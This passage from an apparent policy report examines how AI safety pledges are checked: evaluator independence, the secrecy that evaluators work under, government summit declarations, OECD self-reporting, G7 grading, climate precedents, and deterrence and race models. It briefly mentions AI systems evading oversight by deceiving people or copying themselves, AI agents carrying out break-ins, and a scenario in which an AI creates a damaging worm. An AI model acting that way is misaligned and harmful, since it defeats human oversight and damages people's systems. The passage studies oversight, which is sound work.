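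Neither METR nor Transluce is entirely self-sufficient. AI companies give METR extensive free use of their models, which it needs for research and engineering, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Goodfire's independence is easier to question. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Its findings may help OpenAI build safer models, but they are weaker evidence for anyone who wants an outside judgment of the company.

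Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked or studied with people at the companies. Strict rules against such ties could leave evaluations to accountants who would miss technical problems.

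An evaluator may also soften its findings so that the company invites it back. So far there is little sign of this at METR. It criticised Anthropic's risk reports in May and again in November, and Anthropic expanded METR's access in between. OpenAI signed its agreement less than a month after METR published the weaknesses in its monitoring. But these disagreements were fairly easy for the companies to accept. METR agreed that the July models were low-risk, and a finding that Anthropic is making progress twice as fast is unlikely to deter investors. No evaluator has yet published a finding that would force one of these companies to withhold a valuable product.

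#### Keeping secrets

Evaluators need to keep some information secret, or no company will give them access. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

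An evaluator bound by these rules can know that a company's public account is misleading and be unable to prove it. METR and Apollo respond by telling readers where evidence is missing and how much it matters. In November this worked acceptably well, because Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and quote from the private report. It would work less well if a company disputed the conclusions, because readers would have to decide whom to believe when both sides had seen the evidence but only the company was free to reveal it.

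Someone with legal powers could settle such a dispute without publishing the secrets. Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report.

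## Governments' pledges on AI and who checks them

Legislators can demand evidence even if an evaluator has promised to keep it secret. Governments have also made promises about AI, mostly to one another. These promises are vaguer than the companies', and fewer people check them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

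The participants were much less definite about what they would do. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and a government that did nothing could say that action was not yet appropriate. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous abilities. Each would build risk-based policies, while recognising that "our approaches may differ". Outsiders could check only the smaller promises. The participants resolved to support international research on AI safety, and an independent interim scientific report on the risks came out before the next summit. They also looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and did.

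At that summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a more specific text. MLex (2024) reported that China attended but did not join the agreement. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two severe risks. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers said they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris.

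This promise specified a product and a date, unlike most of the governments' promises, but it was hard to break because it committed them only to an ambition. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and no minister had to explain why. The companies had accepted a firmer version of the same deadline in Seoul a day before the ministers met, so outsiders could name the companies that missed it.

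In Paris, the French hosts shifted the focus towards access to AI, jobs and energy use. The statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI noted the earlier safety commitments without adding to them. According to *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), 62 countries, the EU and the African Union accepted the statement, but the United States and Britain rejected it. Britain said the statement did not adequately address national security.

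The United States returned to the signatories at the New Delhi summit of February 2026, where it and China both endorsed the declaration, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The 86 countries and two international organisations that signed agreed that secure and trustworthy AI was "foundational to building trust", but they made no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted. The closing section of a draft released by the Council of the EU already described the guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding". It is hard to see how a signer could clearly breach the declaration.

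### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 governments started with a promise that outsiders could check. In October 2023 their leaders told ministers to finish a policy framework for advanced AI "by the end of this year" (G7 (2023)), and the ministers did. But the promise was only to write rules, so the governments had kept it once the rules existed. The 11 actions in the resulting Hiroshima code of conduct are for companies and other organisations that choose to adopt it.

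In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, to find ways to "monitor the voluntary application and implementation" of the Hiroshima code of conduct, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and SoftBank were among those that said they would complete it.

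The questions cover seven areas, as listed in CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*:

- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- ways to authenticate AI-generated content
- safety research
- work that advances human and global interests

The G7 had asked for monitoring, but the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out a structured form of self-reporting. An organisation must answer every question at least once a year and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has left nothing blank and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

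Few organisations have reported on the Hiroshima AI Process code. The first batch of reports came from 19 organisations, and the OECD had 25 reports to analyse later in 2025. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). By then 66 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process, so governments were much more willing to endorse the code than companies were to report on it. The OECD has since invited reports from organisations that only supply or use advanced AI, which may raise the total without bringing in any more frontier developers.

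OECD analysts read the reports for a periodic review, and anyone else can compare them online. No government has committed to reading a company's answers or questioning the company about them. Some participants told Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that the exercise had helped them internally. That is plausible, but a company that found it useless had little reason to say so.

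The OECD's one penalty is to remove an organisation from the web page that displays participants' names and logos. It can do this if the organisation reports late, ignores a request for more information, knowingly gives inaccurate answers, or acts in a way that is "not in line with its submission". If an outside monitor such as the Midas Project caught a company contradicting its own answers, it could ask the OECD to delist the company on that last ground. But the OECD does not promise to look for such cases itself, and the penalty does not affect developers that never report, since they are not listed.

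### How Toronto researchers grade the G7

Governments get grades too. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has published annual reports since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit promises. The analysts pick about 20 promises, decide what would count as keeping each one, and search public documents and news for relevant actions. Each of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. The group converts the average into a percentage:

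compliance = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

In 2024, for example, G7 leaders promised to use AI in ways that would make workplaces more inclusive and give people equal chances at work. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave seven members +1 and France 0, for an average of 0.875, or 94% compliance. Full marks required four "strong actions", such as funding research into how AI will change work or adding AI to school curricula. Attending a meeting on the subject counted as a weak action.

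Kirton, who directs the group, averaged its four assessments of compliance with AI promises made between 2018 and 2023 and got 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects since the G7 began. He concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits.

| Summit | AI promise that the group assessed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote retraining for workers who need new skills | 75% |
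| 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| 2021 | Rally partners around a shared approach before a meeting in Paris | 94% |
| 2023 | Tell ministers to set up the Hiroshima Process | 100% |

These promises are too easy to support that conclusion. Both perfect scores were for promises to talk or arrange talks, and none of the four promises required a government to restrict a model or a developer. They were also only four of the 32 AI promises the leaders made at those summits.

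The latest results have the same limitation. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored compliance at 88% for both a promise to help small businesses adopt AI and one about using AI in energy systems. The analysts had fewer promises about risks to choose from than before. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI promises in 2018 dealt with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI did. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticised this turn towards adoption, arguing that no G7 country could on its own manage risks such as stolen model weights.

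Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores have no baseline, so a government gets full marks for training programmes it would have funded anyway. Average compliance with the 2025 promises rose from 75% in the interim report to 80% in the final one, but the interim grades may not have caused the rise, because governments also had five more months to act.

Leaders notice the grades. After the 2015 summit the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told the public that independent institutions were monitoring the G7 and that Germany, with 87%, "comes off pretty well". A leader changing a policy because of a bad score would be stronger evidence that the grades matter.

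### What tracking has done for climate pledges

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is the closest large precedent for having outsiders track national pledges. Each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions and has no legal duty to reach it. But the treaty does legally require each country to submit a new target every five years, which should go further than the last, and to report its emissions and progress every two years. Technical experts review the report, and other governments can then question the country about it. Members also assess their collective progress every five years. The committee that deals with failures must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

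Outside the treaty, two research organisations, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, run the Climate Action Tracker, in which they rate about 40 governments on a scale from "critically insufficient" to "1.5°C compatible". They rate a government's target separately from the policies it has in place, so they can show when a target is easy and when a government is ignoring an ambitious one. The Toronto group measures only whether a government did what it promised, so an easy promise can score as well as a hard one.

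In 2015 the Tracker projected 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under the policies then in place, and ten years later it projected about 2.6°C. Some of that improvement came from a sharp fall in the price of solar panels and batteries, which would have happened to some extent even if no one had rated governments. The projections therefore cannot show how much tracking achieved.

Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) ran survey experiments in the United States and found that criticism from foreign countries increased Americans' support for complying with the Paris Agreement. The effect was strongest when the country was partly complying and weaker when it had done nothing. A government could also weaken the effect by responding to the criticism. Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 900 diplomats and scientists involved in climate policy. Their results suggest that "naming and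 shaming" works best in countries with good political institutions, a worried public and ambitious pledges. Both studies measured opinions rather than emissions, but they suggest that outside criticism helps most where a government is already trying.

Even the Paris Agreement's binding requirement to submit new climate targets has been hard to enforce. Only 13 of the 195 members met the February 2025 deadline, though more than a hundred had submitted targets by the end of the year. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

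Pledges gained more force where citizens could sue over them. In 2021, in a case brought by the coastal town of Grande-Synthe, France's highest administrative court gave the government nine months to take further measures towards its 2030 emissions target. The court could do this because France had put the target into law and both sides could measure emissions. The governments at Bletchley set no similar target for AI that a French town could cite in court.

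### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

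1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would be the easiest to turn into promises that a government could visibly break. Each signer could promise to pass a law, by a set date, that requires incident reports within a fixed number of days or gives outside experts a right of access. Anyone could then check whether the law existed. The first is much harder, because a government could hardly guarantee something that its own experts do not know how to do. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)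 that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

So far the guardrails describe how AI and its developers should behave but set no obligations for governments. The British announcement also does not specify who would check the signers. The Institute may provide more detail in its proposed international standards, which are due before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

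Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An international rule would reach more developers, but Britain will be asking others to guarantee independent checks while its own Institute still tests models only when developers let it.

The plan also needs the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. Each stayed out of one of the earlier summit texts, and both accepted the New Delhi text, which committed them to almost nothing. The G20 has recently had other priorities. In September 2026, under the American presidency, it produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is about productivity and industrial growth. The accompanying objectives encourage members to share information on AI skills and adoption,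 and the G20 (2026) describes support for these objectives as voluntary.

A frightening incident might change what governments will accept. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that rapid progress might become possible only after an AI crisis, just as the Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety norms and the 2008 financial crisis to new bank rules. The summer's break-ins by AI agents have so far produced a voluntary accord in Washington and a proposal in London, so either the break-ins were not serious enough or a crisis alone is not enough. The Helsinki Final Act is a partial counterexample. It was agreed while tensions were easing, because each side wanted something the other could give.

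### Who would follow up

No permanent body keeps a list of what governments promised at the AI summits. Each host chooses its own theme, which is how the Seoul promise about thresholds could disappear from the Paris agenda without anyone formally dropping it. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), Lucia Velasco and colleagues compared ways to give the summits more continuity, including several forms of secretariat, and wanted to keep the meetings focused on advanced AI.

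Even with few powers, a small secretariat could record each promise with its date, ask every signer for a written account before the next summit, and publish the replies along with the names of governments that sent none. In January 2025, it would have asked 27 ministers what had happened to their threshold proposals. It could not make them answer, and the governments that paid for it could limit what it published. OECD staff already work under similar limits, since they collect reports but have no mandate to judge them.

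The Helsinki process had no strong central office in its early years either. It relied on regular review meetings, monitors inside the signatory countries, and a bargain that gave each side a reason to stay.

| | Regular review of past promises | Monitors at home | Something each side wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki process | Yes | Yes, at great personal risk | Accepted borders and détente for the East, human-rights promises for the West |
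| AI summits | Regular meetings, but no set review | Mostly groups that watch companies | Poorer countries want access to AI, but the texts do not trade it for safety |
| Hiroshima Process | Yearly company reports, with no questioning by governments | Anyone can read the reports | A public listing for companies |
| Paris climate agreement | Yes, every two and five years | Campaigners, researchers and sometimes courts | Poorer countries want climate finance, richer ones want wider emissions cuts |
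| Manchester Compact | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Britain offers its Institute's expertise |

Review meetings would be the easiest of the three to add, because governments already meet. The agenda matters most, and in the Manchester Compact Britain could ask for one that puts past conduct first, as Western diplomats did at Belgrade. It could also ask for a rule that each meeting set the date of the next.

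Domestic monitors need a government promise they can cite. The Moscow Helsinki Group could cite the Soviet government's promise to respect individual rights, but the Bletchley participants made no comparable promise. Researchers in London or Washington can freely criticise their governments' AI policies, but there are few commitments they could accuse those governments of breaking. A researcher in China who did the same would also face much greater personal risk.

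The hardest part is agreeing on what governments would get in return for keeping their safety promises. China wants advanced chips that the United States restricts, and many of the countries at the New Delhi summit want cheaper access to computing power and models. American officials might want early warning of accidents in China, and Chinese officials might want the same from American companies. Diplomats could build an exchange from some of these interests, but the summit texts don't contain one, so a government that ignored its safety promises would still receive everything the other signers had offered it.

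## How much detection and penalty a promise needs

A government or company that loses nothing by breaking a promise has little reason to keep it when doing so becomes inconvenient. Economists who study law enforcement have a simple way to calculate how large the loss would need to be. In *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace this approach to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and an influential 1968 article by Gary Becker. The approach was developed for crimes and fines, but the same arithmetic applies to pledges.

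### The basic condition

Suppose a company cares only about money and has promised to finish certain safety tests before it releases an AI model. Three quantities determine whether it keeps the promise:

- g is what the company gains by breaking it, such as the extra sales from an early release.
- p is the probability that somebody finds out.
- L is what the company then loses on average, counting fines, lawsuits, lost customers and lost government favour, and allowing for the chance that nobody acts.

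The company does better to keep its promise when

p × L > g

If g is zero or negative, the company would have run the tests anyway. The pledge is then hollow, however closely anyone monitors it.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model early is worth $50 million to a developer, and that breaking its promise carries a 50% chance of being caught and penalised. The loss it suffers when penalised, L, must then exceed $100 million to deter the breach. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a hundredth of that, so the rest would have to come from customers, lawsuits or an angry government.

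The table shows the expected penalty, p × L, for three sizes of loss. The company keeps its promise only where the figure is above $50 million.

| Chance that somebody finds out | Loss of $1 million | Loss of $80 million | Loss of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $0.5 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $0.9 million | $72 million | $180 million |

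If the company would lose $80 million if caught, raising the chance of discovery from 50% to 90% is enough to make it keep its promise, without any increase in the penalty. If it would lose only $1 million, monitoring makes no difference, because the company would come out $49 million ahead by breaking its promise even if discovery were certain. The chocolate companies were in roughly this position, since everyone knew they had missed their deadlines and nobody penalised them. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models AI developers and the users who may monitor them, also finds that developers tend to provide safe systems when monitoring is fairly cheap and punishment is meaningful.

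In principle, a huge penalty can make up for poor detection. A 1% chance of losing $6 billion has an expected cost of $60 million, enough to protect the promise in the example. Becker favoured high fines partly because they let the state spend less on catching people. But a high penalty works only if someone is willing to impose it, and the politicians behind the cocoa protocol did not revive even a labelling bill.

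### Mistakes and vague promises

Monitors and judges can be wrong in two ways. They may clear a company that broke its promise, or blame one that kept it. If the chances of these errors are a and b, the condition becomes

p × (1 − a − b) × L > g

Wrongly blaming honest companies weakens deterrence because a company that may be punished anyway gains less from behaving well. If monitors miss 20% of violations and wrongly blame honest companies 20% of the time, L in the example has to exceed about $167 million instead of $100 million.

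A vague promise makes a judge more likely to miss a real violation, and also more likely to find one where none occurred. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether a safeguard applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a fair-minded judge could have made either mistake. A company that writes vague promises therefore lowers its expected penalty, even if its monitors are diligent.

The penalty needed also depends on whether it punishes the broken promise or the harm that follows. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a penalty for a dangerous act can be smaller than a penalty for actual harm and deter just as well, because most dangerous acts don't end in harm. This is useful when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that private liability can deter unsafe releases even when the risk is existential, if it is designed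 correctly. Ordinary damages would be a poor design because a large enough catastrophe might leave no company to pay them, whereas a regulator can penalise a skipped test before anyone is hurt.

### How rivals change the gain from breaking a promise

So far the company has had no competitors. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams that lasts about 100 rounds. A team that takes safety precautions pays a small cost. A team that skips them avoids that cost and moves faster, at 1.5 times the speed in the main example. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. But a team that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

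With a 60% chance of disaster, their formulas give these average payoffs per round, in arbitrary units:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

A company gains 10 by becoming unsafe if its rival is safe, and about 30 if its rival is unsafe. The gain is larger in the second case because a company that stays safe will lose the race, so it gives up almost nothing by becoming unsafe. The expected penalty needed to keep it safe therefore roughly triples when its rival becomes unsafe.

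This is why a company may prefer a promise that binds it only if its competitors keep theirs. Such a promise protects it from being careful alone, the worst result in the table. It doesn't remove the temptation to cheat a careful rival, but a penalty worth a little more than 10 would.

By the same formulas, if the risk of disaster is above about 67%, a company does best to match its rival's choice, whether safe or unsafe. If disaster is almost certain, it does best to be safe whatever its rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a similar game, where it is stable for both players to be safe or for both to be unsafe if the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%. At these levels of risk, the companies mainly need confidence in one another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that some scholars think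 the race between countries is already like this, and call it a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they are right depends largely on how dangerous the countries believe AI is.

AI companies have been much more willing to endorse slowing down together than to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

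#### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much harder competition makes it for a lab to slow down. In the model, a lab with one rival accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points (for small risks, the cumulative hazard is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe). The threshold rises to 8.3 points with two rivals and 10.6 with three. If a common rule bound all the labs, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

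Gan also calculates what happens if one of three labs slows down alone. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three follow the same rule, so the lab acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction possible if all three took part. Its two rivals also slow down, reducing the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The companies that cited competition when they weakened their promises to pause were therefore partly right, because a company that stops alone gives up a lot for a much smaller benefit. In this model, however, that benefit is still substantial.

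Gan's numbers are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing lab's threshold for accepting delay fell from 33 times the common rule's to about 7 times.

#### When rivals supply the penalty

Competitors can penalise a broken promise without a government, because each can threaten to speed up if the other cheats. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that can hide their progress until they deploy a new model. If the danger is low, neither firm holds back. If it is high enough, both can hold back however long progress stays hidden. At intermediate levels of danger, their restraint lasts only if each would discover the other's cheating soon enough, because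 a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

The speed of detection therefore matters as well as its probability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking a company's internal research. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is close to what a rival would need to know. But the 2026 accord sets no limit on the pace of improvement, so its signers have no agreed standard to compare the estimate with.

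The rivals' threat is also an unpleasant one, since carrying it out means starting the race that both firms wanted to avoid.

### When companies may refuse to promise

Han and colleagues used their race to compare two kinds of rule. Under a blanket rule, anyone who skips precautions faces a penalty. Under a voluntary commitment, two teams can agree beforehand to be safe, and only a team that breaks such an agreement faces a penalty. The researchers gave the players five possible strategies:

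| Strategy | Commits to safety? | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-operator | Yes | Is safe if the other team also commits, otherwise unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | Does the same, and also penalises a partner who cheats |
| Cheat | Yes | Is always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Is always unsafe |
| Independent safe player | No | Is always safe |

The penalty slows the cheating team down. If the other team imposes it, that team may lose some speed too. An outside institution can impose it instead, and then no player acts as a punisher. Han and colleagues then calculated which strategies would spread among 100 players who tend to copy more successful players.

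The results depend on the risk of disaster. With the speeds used above, there are three ranges:

- Below about 33%, the two teams do better on average if both are unsafe. Open risk-takers prevail, and nobody penalises them because they promised nothing.
- Between about 33% and 78%, the teams would do better if both were safe, but without penalties unsafe players take over. With voluntary commitments, punishers prevail in the lower part of this range and independent safe players in the upper part.
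- Above about 78%, safe players prevail without any help.

The blanket rule did worse. It suppressed beneficial risk-taking, as the model defines it, in the low range when penalties were easy to impose and effective, and it left a lot of unsafe conduct in the middle range when they were less effective. The voluntary system does better in the middle range because committed players are careful only with others who commit. An open risk-taker can't exploit them, so staying out of the agreement brings no advantage.

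The case against blanket penalties is weaker for frontier AI than these results suggest. In this model, a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own gains and hurts nobody outside the race, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the public bore part of the loss, penalties would do harm in a narrower range of cases.

The voluntary system also depends on excellent enforcement. The model has no detection probability, p, because nobody can hide a breach of a commitment. An institution always penalises the breach, and so does a punisher, though a conditional co-operator never does. The penalty is also severe. In the main example, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest rival, so the cheat loses the prize. When Han and colleagues halved the institution's penalty, results in the middle range got worse. The supplement to an earlier paper on the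 same race, Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), includes the risk of being found out, but they did not carry it over to this model.

They state that voluntary promises need this backing: "sanctioning is essential to ensure beneficial outcomes". Their results therefore support letting companies choose whether to make a promise, but penalizing those that break one. The White House commitments of 2023 left companies free to refuse the promises or to break them.

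Enforcement matters more when there are more competitors. Han and colleagues report that as the number of competitors grows, the range of conditions in which safety prevails without intervention disappears.

### What these models omit

In Han and colleagues' race, a team can refuse to commit but cannot withdraw a commitment halfway through. Real companies often can. If openly withdrawing a promise would cost a company R, perhaps through bad publicity, the promise holds only if both p × L and R are greater than g. Suppose that in the $50 million example a company faced a 90% chance of losing $200 million for a breach, but could withdraw its promise at a cost of $10 million. The company would withdraw the promise rather than breach it, and stronger monitoring and penalties for breaches would not prevent that. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause by announcing a new policy, and the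 soy traders' association announced that it was leaving the moratorium.

The models also treat a company as a single decision-maker. Employees who believe in a promise can lower g, because managers who break it may lose staff they need, and they can raise p by reporting the breach. Employees can't do much if executives overrule them and nobody outside hears about it, as reportedly happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The gains and losses may also fall on different people, since an executive might get the credit for an early release while shareholders pay the fine.

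Finally, p and L can change after a company makes its promise. SB 53 raised L for the largest developers less than two years after the Seoul commitments. Negligence suits could raise it further where pledges have made a precaution standard practice. In one scenario that Wildeford describes, a company's careless development lets its AI create a computer worm that causes widespread damage. The resulting claim could be much larger than any fine under SB 53. A company that expects such changes has a reason to keep promises that look unenforceable today, but also a reason to promise less.
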